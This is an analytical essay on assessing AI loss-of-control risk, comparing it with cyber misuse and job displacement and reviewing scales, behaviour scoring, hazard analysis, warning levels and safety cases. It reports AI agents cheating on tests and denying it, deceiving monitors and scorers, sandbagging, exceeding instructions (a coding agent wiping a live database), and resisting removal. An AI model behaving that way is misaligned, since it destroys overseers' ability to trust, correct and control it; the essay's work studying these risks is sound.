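Internal use also means that assessors must examine both the company and the model. Carlucci and colleagues analysed an imaginary frontier developer, based on public documents, in which coding agents could change the company's own software. They looked for ways people could lose control without any single part failing. For example, reviewers might approve each of an agent's changes to security rules because it looks harmless by itself, even though the changes together leave the company poorly protected. A monitor that takes half an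 hour to respond might work as designed and still be too slow.

The documents named someone with the power to widen a model's deployment but nobody with the power to narrow it. Real companies may well have such a person and not disclose it, but outsiders would need to know this to judge the risk, and they couldn't find out by testing the model. A company's own weaknesses also matter for cyber misuse, since a hacker could steal a model, but security auditors have long experience of looking for those.

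Loss of control is also harder to assess when agents work in groups. Ziosi and colleagues found that most assessments cover isolated models, and that tests of many interacting agents remain underdeveloped. The statistical example depended on each run being independent. Runs are not independent when agents can exchange messages, because one agent's mistake can become an instruction to the rest.

Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a forbidden message board. A tester who runs 100 agents separately will probably see nothing. If the company later runs 10,000 agents together, there is a 63% chance that at least one will start a board, and others may join it, as OpenAI's ExploitGym agents did. Attackers can use large groups of agents too, but a tester can check for cyber misuse by giving a group a target and seeing whether it succeeds. Testing for loss of control requires anticipating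 what the group might do on its own.

### Why cyber risk is also hard to assess

This contrast arguably overstates how reliable cyber testing is. Although a successful attack proves that a model has a capability, a model that fails in testing may still have it. Ziosi and colleagues explain that tests miss what a model can do because testers may give it less computing power, fewer attempts or worse tools than later users will have. OpenAI accepts this point when it treats a one-time capability test as a lower bound. A well-funded attacker could run a model a million times and find an attack that a tester's 300 runs would probably miss.

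Attackers also adapt. In one competition cited by the Singapore Consensus, participants made over 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of 19 deployed AI systems. A company that says its safeguards will stop criminals is therefore also claiming that something won't happen, and its opponents can learn from failed attempts. Even someone who could measure a model's skill perfectly would not know how many people will misuse it or how well their targets will defend themselves.

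Models can distort cyber tests as well. Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cyber tasks and found that all of them cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes the same problem in a test of web research, where in some cases the model recognised the test and decrypted the answers. Test results can therefore overstate a model's capability if it cheats, or understate it if it deliberately does badly.

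These objections remove much of the difference in difficulty between assessing cyber misuse and assessing loss of control when a developer wants to rule out a cyber capability or show that its safeguards will hold. They reduce that difference less when the model clearly has the capability, because testers can then check the attack itself, compare it with what criminals already do and treat the model as dangerous without knowing anything about its motives. A comparable finding for loss of control, such as evidence that a model could evade its overseers, does not establish whether the model would do so.

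Part of the remaining gap could shrink as researchers build better tests of propensity and collect more records of small incidents. But cyber testing may also get harder, for the same reason that loss of control is already hard to assess. If a model can deliberately fail a hacking test, a low score is reassuring only if the developer has grounds to believe the model was trying.

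## Methods for assessing loss of control

No single test can show that people will keep control of a model, so assessors use several methods. They grade how bad an outcome would be, score a model's behaviour, search a company's procedures for weak points and track warning signs. Developers then have to argue from this evidence that it is safe to continue. The methods differ greatly in how much an outsider can check without the company's help.

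### Apollo Research's scale

Laws and company policies use "loss of control" for anything from a coding tool that ignores instructions to the end of humanity. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) divides this range into three degrees. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

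Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) use a real case in their playbook to show why a shared scale would help. A coding agent wiped a company's live database despite an instruction not to change anything. This could count as loss of control under the EU's Code of Practice, which refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct a model, but not under the International AI Safety Report's definition, which requires that people have no clear path to regaining control.

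To build the scale, the researchers read 130 works from universities, think tanks and governments. They kept passages that explained in detail how an AI system could cause a particular outcome and that met at least one of four published definitions of loss of control, which left 40 scenarios. Only 12 of these described the outcome concretely enough to estimate its cost.

Four of the 12 scenarios end in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics and two in the disruption of critical infrastructure. The other four involve a large war, a cybersecurity incident, the manipulation of people, and economic disruption. The economic harm results from losing control of AI, unlike displacement by AI that does what its buyer wanted. The researchers classed the extinction scenarios as strict, the other eight as bounded, and none as deviations. In one bounded scenario, an AI system locks administrators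 out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow drastically. People eventually take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow.

Stix and colleagues wanted to place each scenario by its severity, meaning how many people it affects and how badly, and its persistence, meaning how hard it is to stop the harm from continuing. They used economic cost as a proxy for both. For half the scenarios they found a published estimate for a similar event, and for the rest they made rough calculations of their own. They then converted each cost to a scale from 0 to 100:

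score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

The scale is logarithmic. An event that costs $1 scores 0, one that costs $550 trillion scores 100, and each tenfold rise in cost adds about 7 points. A $1 million accident scores 41, and a $1.4 billion disaster, which costs 1,400 times as much, scores 62. The researchers call these units arbitrary.

The boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control is $1.4 billion in losses. The researchers based it on a 2011 US government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused at least $1 billion in losses. They adjusted that figure for inflation. The same assessment used a threshold of $100 million for floods, earthquakes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, so a lower boundary would have been about as easy to defend. A lower boundary would not change the classification of any of the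 12 scenarios, all of which cost about $30 billion or more, but it could change how a real accident is classified.

Cost is a reasonable proxy for severity but a poor one for persistence. The researchers used the same dollar figure on both axes, so their graph plots only one measurement. Suppose one agent destroys a bank's records in a minute and then stops, while another copies itself across the internet for years and does a little damage each day. If the total costs are equal, both events appear at the same point on the graph, even though people have lost control much more completely in the second.

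Stix and colleagues infer from the lack of scenarios with little damage that loss of control should not include deviations. This is weak evidence, because people rarely write detailed scenarios about minor accidents. Judged by its damage, the Hugging Face attack would probably be a deviation, like a shopping agent buying something without asking. The researchers accept that some deviations may be early signs of something worse, but the scale cannot identify these because it grades the damage and not how the system got out of control. It also gives no probabilities and leaves out the gradual disempowerment of people, which is much of what others mean by passive loss of control.

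Anyone can redo the calculations, but they don't help to check a company because they use no information about it. The playbook's practical advice is more useful for that. It recommends examining where people deploy an AI system, what resources it can reach and what they authorise it to do. For example, an email agent might need permission to read a mailbox and draft replies, but not to send them. An auditor can inspect those permissions without knowing anything about the model's motives, but also has to check that the agent can't gain more permissions.

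### Scoring a model's behaviour

In November 2026, Huang and colleagues published a method for predicting which models are most likely to get out of control. They gave 13 models 29 tasks and grouped the results into three factors, each scored from 0 to 1.

The first factor is misaligned motive. In one task, the researchers found dilemmas that a model always answered the same way, then made that answer threaten the model's survival and checked whether it switched. The second is harmful capability, which covers working autonomously, hacking, and knowledge relevant to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The third is the ability to evade monitoring. For example, a model that has just deleted a script has to explain the deletion to a monitor, and it scores higher if the monitor accepts a false excuse.

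The researchers multiply a model's values for motive, capability and evasion to get an overall score. A model with 0.4 for motive, 0.7 for capability and 0.4 for evasion would score about 0.11. A low value on any factor lowers the overall score, which reflects an idea from criminology that serious harm requires a motive, the ability to act and weak supervision. The 13 models scored between 0.06 and 0.17. These scores are not probabilities, and nobody knows what score would be dangerous.

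Huang and colleagues then compared the scores with failures in their 400 simulated cases. Across models, the correlation between the score and the average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. This is a strong correlation, but with only 13 models, a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.95. Even this interval treats the models as independent, although five of them belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. When they compared scores and failures for each model in each scenario, the correlation fell to 0.57. The method therefore seems better at ranking models than at predicting which situations will lead to failures.

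The researchers claim that capability alone does not explain the differences in risk, and they have reasonable evidence for this, including the contrast between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Many models were also good at recognising that someone was monitoring them (an average score of 0.71) but averaged only 0.21 for sabotaging the monitoring. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was especially aware of monitoring but rarely acted on that awareness. Capability still matters, since larger models and those that reason at length tended to score higher overall. A stronger test of the claim would compare how well capability alone predicts failures with how well the full score does.

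More seriously, some of the instructions in the simulated cases push the model towards the harmful aim. In one published example, they tell the model to copy attack code into a hidden folder before deleting a sample of malware. Another set casts the model as the supreme authority over the design of future AI. A model that fails such a case may just be following bad instructions, which is closer to misuse than to loss of control. The failure rate also depends on the monitor, GPT-4.1, which is much older than most of the models it judged.

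Developers can still use the results to find and fix particular faults. Extra training aimed at the worst motives of one Qwen model cut its failure rate from 32% to 25%. Telling the monitor which tricks that model favoured brought the rate down to 22%. Outsiders can run the same tests on any public model without the developer's permission, but not on a model that exists only inside a company. A model that hides its motives during tests would also get a misleadingly low score.

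A simpler method is to count how often an agent cheats at its tasks. This requires no theory of the model's motives, and outsiders can do it too, as peralice did with Claude Fable 5.2.

A cheating rate is evidence about a model's propensities, and it is relevant to loss of control because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for ways to cheat. It does not show whether a model could escape its overseers or how much harm its cheating would do. A model that cheats in half its runs by copying an answer key may be easy to catch and stop, and could be far less dangerous than one that cheats once in a thousand runs by breaking into a server.

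The cheating rate also depends heavily on the test. In peralice's experiment, adding one sentence to the prompt cut it from 34% to 7%. Even a low rate can produce many cases of cheating for a company that runs agents at scale. At 1%, 10,000 runs would include about 100.

### Looking for hazards in the company

Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and chemical processing have long known that accidents can happen even when every part works as designed. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) adapts one of their approaches to AI. The approach describes an organisation as a set of controllers that each give orders to a process and get feedback from it. A manager who approves an agent's work is a controller, and so is a program that blocks the agent from certain files. Control is lost when the process leaves its safe limits,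 whether or not anything has broken.

In June 2026, Carlucci and colleagues applied three such techniques to their imaginary developer, drawing on published safety frameworks, system cards, laws and research.

One technique is Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), in which analysts treat a company's documents as a design and ask who is meant to do each job and how that person would know it had worked. This produced about 50 findings. For example, the documents assign no one to keep the rules on access up to date, to report incidents or to carry out the assessment of catastrophic risk that the law requires. The technique can only reveal gaps in the documents, and a company may have someone doing each job without saying so publicly.

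In Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts identify the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who controls what, list the ways each command could be unsafe, and work out the causes. For example, a command to shut down an agent is unsafe if it comes after the agent has done harm. It might come late because staff had to wait for approval, or because an alert sat in a queue. No component has failed in either case, so a test of the model or the off switch would not reveal the problem.

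With the third technique, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), analysts look at how ordinary work can wear down a good system. Carlucci and colleagues found four patterns:

- Staff loosen several controls at once because they are all under the same pressure. They grant exceptions, remove alerts that seldom catch anything and stretch the same reviewers over more code.
- A new model replaces an old one overnight, while the monitors are still set up for the old one.
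- The agent's own code and tests fill the company's software, so its mistakes become part of the standard that reviewers use to judge its later work.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation first and then look for confirmation that the code does what the agent wrote.

FRAM assumes that people and machines are doing their best in imperfect conditions, so it does not suit an agent that is trying to evade its monitors. It also requires analysts to watch people at work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only documents describing how the work should be done. All three techniques depend on judgement, and another team might find different hazards in the same material. The researchers did not rank the hazards by likelihood or severity because the necessary data are not public.

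Hazard analysis is best at finding problems that tests of the model miss, but poor at estimating how much risk there is. Barrett and colleagues say their version does not address alignment or whether a company should train a more capable model.

An outsider can search the published documents for gaps, as Carlucci and colleagues did, but checking for gradual decay requires internal records, such as the time between an alert and a response, the number of exceptions to the rules and the amount of agent-written code per reviewer. Carlucci and colleagues propose that companies publish summaries of these figures and give the full data to a designated auditor in confidence. This is a sensible compromise because the details could also help an attacker.

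### Warning levels

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, has borrowed a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for attacks. Analysts first agree on indicators, the signs they would expect to see if a threat were growing. They then look for indications, which are documented cases of those signs. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) propose seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission, pursuing the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift in behaviour.

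An analyst uses reports from research and real use to choose a warning level from 0 to 5. At Level 1, the signs appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 includes a consistent pattern of them. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, controls have broken down, corrections don't work and the harm is large-scale.

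The Hugging Face attack shows that these levels are hard to apply. One analyst could choose Level 1 because the attack began in a test. Another could choose Level 4 because the agents took resources without permission, deceived an automated scorer, coordinated to get around human control and did measurable damage. The criteria for Level 4 end with "and/or", so it is unclear how many a case must meet. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues took no position on the level when they published in February 2026.

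Some of the indications are also weak evidence of loss of control. The think tank counts insecure code as an example of pursuing the wrong goal, citing a study that found security flaws in about 12% of more than 7,700 AI-generated files. Human programmers write insecure code too, and such flaws are little help in judging whether people can still direct the model.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that control could fail in ways nobody has listed, that dangerous systems may already be in wide use by Level 4, and that AI may act faster than people can respond. A rise in the level may therefore come too late to be a useful warning. Anyone can apply the method to public incidents, but the result depends on companies noticing and disclosing them. When an intrusion goes undetected for three months, as happened at Anthropic, the level is too low during that time.

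### Safety cases and staged reviews

The methods described so far produce evidence, and someone must then judge whether it is sufficient. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The writers of a safety case break its main claim into smaller claims, support each with evidence and explain why that evidence is sufficient. Reporting a list of test scores does not require that explanation.

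In September 2026, OpenAI extended the idea of safety cases from deployment to training in its guidelines for frontier reinforcement learning runs. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge as models improve, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

The journalist 卜淑情 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that the argument must cover three layers of protection. Developers must check that training does not reward bad behaviour, including by using agents to find and repair flawed training tasks. They must isolate the model from other systems and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. They also need monitors that catch known kinds of misalignment, and a run pauses automatically if staff do not respond to a priority alert in time.

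Several layers of safeguards can make a disaster very unlikely, but only if they fail independently. Suppose agents try to break out in 1 run in 100, containment fails in 1 attempt in 100, and monitoring misses 1 escape in 100. If the failures are independent, an unnoticed escape happens in 1 run in a million. But if any agent that breaks out can also switch off the monitor, it happens in 1 run in 10,000. A safety case therefore has to show that the same fault won't defeat two layers, which testing each layer separately cannot do.

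OpenAI's guidelines assign a colleague outside the group that wrote the case to look for such flaws. This colleague writes a dissenting report with an independent view of the risk, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. This makes a run easier to stop than under the Preparedness Framework, in which the Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. However, the dissenter and the people with a veto all work for OpenAI, which loses time and money if a run stops.

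Under the guidelines, auditors should also get enough access to check the argument, and OpenAI should publish what it learns from investigating serious misalignment. Both would be improvements, but OpenAI was still implementing the guidelines when it announced them. Outsiders would learn most if OpenAI published the safety cases and dissenting reports themselves, with sensitive security details removed.

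OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a review before a model moves to the next stage. The company contains models during research, tests their alignment before staff use them widely, and adds protections against misuse before release. Reviewing models at each stage is a better way to assess loss of control than a single review before release, because the danger starts with internal use.

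According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI now trains models in development without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. The company can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of being ordered to. An auditor could easily test that figure with a surprise drill. But the 35 seconds start when someone gives the order, so a fast shutdown would not have helped in June 2026, when OpenAI's staff saw an alert and decided that the run could continue.

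### Anthropic's risk reports

A safety case for a training run covers one decision, while Anthropic's risk reports cover the whole company's position on a given date. Huang and colleagues note that Anthropic's February 2026 report and a similar report by METR consider whether models have the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm. The means are a model's capabilities, the motive is a harmful propensity, and the opportunity depends on what the model can access and how well people monitor it. A company that cannot rule out a harmful motive can therefore still argue that the risk is low if it shows that the model has little opportunity to act on it.

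Anthropic states its conclusions in words rather than numbers, so when it later raised its assessment of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", readers could not tell whether it thought the risk had doubled or risen tenfold. Its reports can also go out of date before the next one appears three to six months later. If Anthropic gives its staff a more capable model in the meantime, monitors that worked well on the old model may miss more of what the new one does.

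Readers can compare successive reports and check whether incidents contradict Anthropic's predictions, but they cannot check evidence that Anthropic leaves out. The company also decides what to investigate and how to describe the results.

### Outside evaluators in the building

Embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside a company for a time, can see much of what published reports leave out. The METR and Redwood Research investigators at OpenAI, for example, could read the agents' private reasoning about the Hugging Face attack, which Hugging Face's records did not contain. But they had only six days, and they began weeks after the attack ended.

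Outside evaluators would be more useful if they assessed models earlier. The outlet that published 卜淑情's article reported on September 23 that OpenAI would let outside organisations assess safety while a model was still in training or development. Those organisations might then find a fault before OpenAI's staff start relying on the model.

In May 2026, Apollo Research argued that evaluators should have "white-box" access, which lets them examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. Apollo's business is testing models, so it has an interest in getting more access. Its argument is still sound, because signals inside a model can reveal that it has recognised a test when its answers do not.

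Evaluators can work inside a company without being independent of it. If the company chooses them, decides what they may see and can end the arrangement at any time, they have a reason to avoid conclusions that would lose them their access. They would be much more independent if they could choose what to examine, publish without the company's approval and stay on after reporting a problem. Evaluators with those rights could read the dissenting reports, measure how long staff take to answer alerts and order the surprise shutdown drill themselves.

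## Why economic displacement sits outside the safety frameworks

An auditor could test some safety measures inside a frontier developer, for example by timing a shutdown drill, but would find little there about how many people the company's models will put out of work. Managers at other companies decide on those job cuts, often long after a model's release. Developers therefore publish data, forecasts and policy proposals about job loss rather than setting thresholds for it.

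### Why blocking a release is a poor remedy

Safeguards against misuse depend on recognising dangerous requests. A classifier can learn to recognise attack code, but a request to summarise an insurance claim looks the same whether it comes from a clerk or from a system that has replaced the clerk. To prevent the replacement, a developer would have to refuse ordinary office work for everybody, including companies that want to get more done with their existing staff.

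A threshold would also require a forecast, and economists have a poor record of predicting which jobs will disappear. In a March 2026 study, two Anthropic economists, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, cited a prominent attempt to identify jobs that companies could move abroad, which classed about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable. A decade later, most of those jobs still had healthy employment growth. Even studies of the past effects of industrial robots on employment reach opposite conclusions.

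Anthropic's (2026) Economic Policy Framework gives another reason, that any firm slowing down alone "simply cedes the market" to those that do not. That may be true, but it doesn't distinguish economic displacement from the other risks, since Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause for much the same reason.

A better reason is that governments can repair some of the harm from displacement afterwards. They can give a laid-off accountant an income and help her find other work, but they can't compensate someone who died because a cyberattack shut down a hospital. Money can't repair all the harm from job loss, though. Amodei writes that people's need for meaning, purpose and agency ultimately matters more than providing for them economically, and that policy cannot address it directly.

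### What has happened to jobs so far

The most detailed evidence comes from the records of ADP, a US payroll company. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, an estimate of how far language models could take over their tasks.

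The study found no economy-wide displacement. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations.

Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the other groups, up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

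Most of the gap came from firms hiring fewer young people. Dismissals accounted for less of it, and base pay hardly changed. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced staff, in those where people mostly use it as an aid. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at replacing knowledge found in textbooks and manuals, which new graduates have, than knowledge that comes from practice.

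The gap remains when the researchers exclude technology firms or control for remote work and higher interest rates. But it shrinks when they control for education, and exposed and unexposed occupations had at times begun to diverge before ChatGPT. The ADP sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers' summary, adds that estimates controlling for each firm's overall hiring now depend more on how the researchers set up the analysis. They present the results as descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the gap.

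Other studies find a smaller effect. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), which reviews this research, cites a 2025 paper by Chandar, one of the ADP researchers. He found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations in the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey. The review also cites Iscenko and Curto Millet, who found that within highly exposed occupations, advertisements for junior and senior posts had fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. According to *The Capability Transfer* (2026), the European Central Bank and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, attribute most of the weakness in youth employment to a cooling economy and a long-running skills mismatch.

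These findings conflict less than they seem to. The household survey is too small to give precise figures for young people in particular occupations, and advertisements don't show whom a firm hired. AI has plausibly reduced entry-level hiring in some occupations, though nobody can say by how much. The evidence that it had not caused mass unemployment by mid-2026 is considerably stronger.

McCrory reached a similar conclusion about the economy as a whole. Fortune reported in July 2026 that, after 18 months of research at Anthropic, he saw no significant effect from AI on the US labour market. A month earlier, Amodei had written that significant, enduring job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". The two statements are compatible because McCrory described the present and Amodei a possible future. Employment data so far offer little support for Amodei's warning, so it depends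 almost entirely on his forecast of AI progress.

### Tracing a job loss to AI

Suppose a software company loses a big customer, faces higher borrowing costs, buys an AI support agent and cuts its help desk from 50 people to 30. If it would have cut to 40 without the agent, AI accounts for ten of the 20 lost jobs. But nobody can observe what the company would have done, and its managers may not know either.

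Researchers face the same difficulty with whole occupations. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) finds that pay grew more slowly in occupations more exposed to AI, while employment growth had no significant relationship with exposure. The slower pay growth may not be an effect of AI, because the same occupations already had slower pay growth from 2015 to 2019, before generative AI, perhaps because a given raise is a smaller percentage of a high salary.

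Since March 2025, New York has required companies that give the state notice of a mass layoff to say on the form whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed. About a year later, more than 160 companies had filed notices and none had ticked the box, according to the National Law Review. HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026) notes that the companies included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, all of which had discussed adopting AI tools.

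The empty boxes are weak evidence that AI eliminated no jobs. Some employers may have had other reasons for the layoffs, while others may have left them blank to avoid bad publicity. More importantly, layoff notices don't count graduates whom companies never hired, and the payroll data show the change as reduced hiring.

### Laws that would require reporting

In June 2026, New York's legislature passed a bill that would require businesses to report AI's effects on hiring as well as layoffs. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026) would apply to businesses operating in the state that have more than 50 employees or publicly traded shares. Each year they would have to estimate how many people they displaced, how many they hired and how many vacancies they left unfilled because of AI. They would also describe how they use AI and who oversees it. The state's labour department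 would publish the combined results by industry, place and size of business.

The bill counts any change due "in full or in part" to AI. Under that wording, the software company's count could include all 20 lost jobs or only ten. The CHRO Association, which represents heads of human resources, warns that unfilled posts will be especially hard to attribute. A company that fails to report has 90 days to correct the failure before it faces a penalty of up to $500 a day, or about $180,000 a year, which would matter little to a large bank.

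National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026) describes the requirement as the first of its kind in the United States. Companies would file their first reports by March 1, 2027, according to the law firm Thompson Coburn. But Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed the bill by September 4, when a local news site published *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026).

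The federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would require companies to tell the Secretary of Labor every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained substantially because of AI, and how many posts they had decided not to refill (Workplace Privacy Report, 2025). The bill began in the Senate, and the Office of Congressman Steven Horsford's *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs* (2026) announced a House version on June 19.

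It was one of six bills on AI and work introduced in Congress in the year to March 15, 2026, according to GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*. Most of the bills' provisions would improve data or support training. GovAI questions whether employers can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) calls the wider set of proposals "a soup, not a plan".

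Even imperfect reports could be useful if companies used the same method every year, because a sharp rise would then suggest a real change. But the reports would come from employers that use AI, and they would place no conditions on releasing a model.

### What developers publish instead

Anthropic regularly publishes data on work through its Economic Index, which sorts conversations with Claude by occupation and task. It also separates automation, where the model does a task for someone, from augmentation, where the two work on it together. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used this split in their payroll study. The June 2026 edition of the index added hourly data and the first findings from a survey of users about their work.

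The index measures use of Claude, not employment. Augmentation accounted for 53% of conversations in the Claude app in February 2026, up from 52% three months earlier, according to PPC Land. Over a similar period, Anthropic found that coding work was moving from the app to more automated workflows run by other software. Neither finding shows whether a customer then cut staff or took on more projects.

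Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* (September 2026) treats every job as a bundle of tasks and models how the US economy changes as AI assists with some tasks, takes over others and creates new ones. It gives three scenarios for 2030 without saying how likely each is.

| Scenario | GDP compared with no AI | Workers' share of income | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest: AI matters about as much as the internet did | 1.6% higher | 59.4% | Within the historical range |
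| Substantial: AI can do half of all knowledge work | 8.3% higher | 56.1% | Within the historical range |
| Extreme: AI does nearly all knowledge tasks on its own | 32.4% higher | 45.2% | Above typical recession levels |

In the extreme scenario, total labour income is about $20 trillion, roughly what it would have been without AI, so nearly all the extra income goes to the owners of capital. Pay falls by more than 10% for knowledge workers but rises for others, such as builders and electricians. When Anthropic surveyed almost 11,000 Americans about AI's future, the typical answers implied an outcome close to the substantial scenario.

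The model leaves out recessions, government responses and highly capable robots, and it doesn't follow individual workers. Some outside economists who read a draft doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all. Others thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. The scenarios are useful for working out what a belief about AI implies for wages, but they are not evidence for that belief.

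Anthropic's June framework proposes a response for each of three levels of disruption:

- **At about 5% unemployment**, governments would prepare. They would extend investment accounts to more people, possibly holding shares in AI companies. Wage insurance would top up the pay of displaced workers who take worse-paid jobs. For example, a worker who goes from $70,000 a year to $50,000 might get half the difference for a limited time. Tax credits would reward firms that move staff into substantially different roles when they adopt AI.
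- **At about 10%**, governments would extend unemployment insurance automatically. They would also pay for basic needs when a worker's benefits run out or a new jobseeker can't find work.
- **Above historical peaks**, they would replace income for much of the workforce over long periods. Anthropic names candidates such as a universal basic income and taxes on AI use, but is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies".

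Anthropic is fairly frank about the drawbacks of these policies. Wage insurance helped people return to work in US studies, but results from Canada and Germany were less encouraging. Retention credits can keep unproductive firms in business and invite fraud. Investment accounts need years to grow, so they would do little for anyone who loses a job soon. In a lasting economic restructuring, some of the early measures could do harm by tying people's income more tightly to employment.

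These levels closely resemble the thresholds in a safety framework, but they would trigger action by governments, not Anthropic. At 10% unemployment, when tens of millions of families would already be living with the disruption, Anthropic would support regulating how fast firms displace workers, provided the regulation applied to everyone.

The unemployment rate could also fail to reflect much of the economic harm. A hiring gap among young people in some occupations barely changes it, and in a future close to the substantial scenario, unemployment would be only about 5%. Anthropic recognises that pay and job quality can decline while people stay employed. It suggests also watching wages and labour's share of income, but sets no trigger for either.

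OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), first published in April, makes more sweeping proposals. According to The Decoder, they include a public wealth fund that would pay citizens directly, higher capital gains taxes for top earners, corporate taxes on AI earnings, and trials of a four-day week without loss of pay. It also proposes safety nets for workers that expand automatically and "containment playbooks" for rogue AI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). OpenAI therefore discusses jobs and loss of control together when it advises governments, even though its safety frameworks cover only the second. In a June update, OpenAI said it had received more than 400 responses and was reviewing candidates for grants.

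Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that Sam Altman called the paper a starting point, while critics called it a cover for "regulatory nihilism". Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that Anthropic's proposals would bring accusations of using frightening scenarios as marketing. Motives are hard to prove, but the companies' commitments are easier to see, and they are mostly research money. In June, Fortune reported that Anthropic had promised $200 million, including for trials of promising policies, but had given few details. Anthropic also says it is willing to pay its "fair share" of future taxes, though somebody else would have to set the amount.

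### Displacement as a route to losing control

Separating job loss from loss of control assumes that people who lose their jobs keep their say over how society runs. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Gradual Disempowerment*, arguing that humanity could permanently lose control of its institutions through ordinary economic competition, even without an AI takeover.

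Their argument begins with the claim that institutions serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, and partly because institutions need people. Companies need staff and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that ignores its people's interests risks strikes, lost revenue and an army that refuses orders.

If AI can do this work better and more cheaply, each institution has a reason to replace people, and those that hold back lose ground to rivals. As institutions depend less on human cooperation, they have less reason to provide what people want. The effects also spread to politics and culture. For example, a company that earns billions with almost no staff can lobby for rules that suit it and fund media that make those rules popular. Each replacement may look sensible to the manager who approves it, but Kulveit and colleagues think the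 combined result could be effectively irreversible, because people would no longer have the economic or political power to undo it.

This is passive loss of control across a whole society, and displacement is one of its main causes. Testing a single model could not detect it, because every model involved might be doing what its user asked.

Pensioners have power without working: they vote, own property and get a great deal from governments. But they live in countries that still depend on other people's labour, so their example doesn't show what would happen if almost nobody's labour were needed. Oil states are a closer comparison. Governments funded by oil revenue instead of taxes are often less accountable to their people, yet Norway, whose institutions were strong before it found oil, has remained a strong democracy. This suggests that a country's laws and politics when the money arrives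 matter as much as where the money comes from.

A second objection is that well-aligned AI would help people see the danger and avoid it. A citizen could ask an AI adviser which policies would weaken her influence, and vote accordingly. This would help people who don't know the risks, but Kulveit and colleagues are mainly describing a problem of competition. A government may know that replacing its civil servants with AI weakens democracy and do it anyway if it fears falling behind a rival state. Preventing this would require agreements that also bind its rivals, and AI advisers might or might not make those easier to reach.

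The timing is also uncertain. The argument depends on AI replacing most human work, and the payroll data show nothing close to that. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that US workers' share of income fell to a record low of 53% in the second quarter of 2026, but the share was already shrinking. The figure must also use a different measure from Anthropic's, which starts at about 60%. Even Anthropic's extreme scenario leaves workers with 45% in 2030. The mechanism is plausible, but there is little evidence yet that it is operating on the scale the paper describes.

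If Kulveit and colleagues are right, however, the developers' economic proposals address only part of the problem. A basic income would keep people fed but leave them dependent on a government that no longer needed anything from them. Broad ownership of AI companies might protect people somewhat better, provided the shares carried real voting power.

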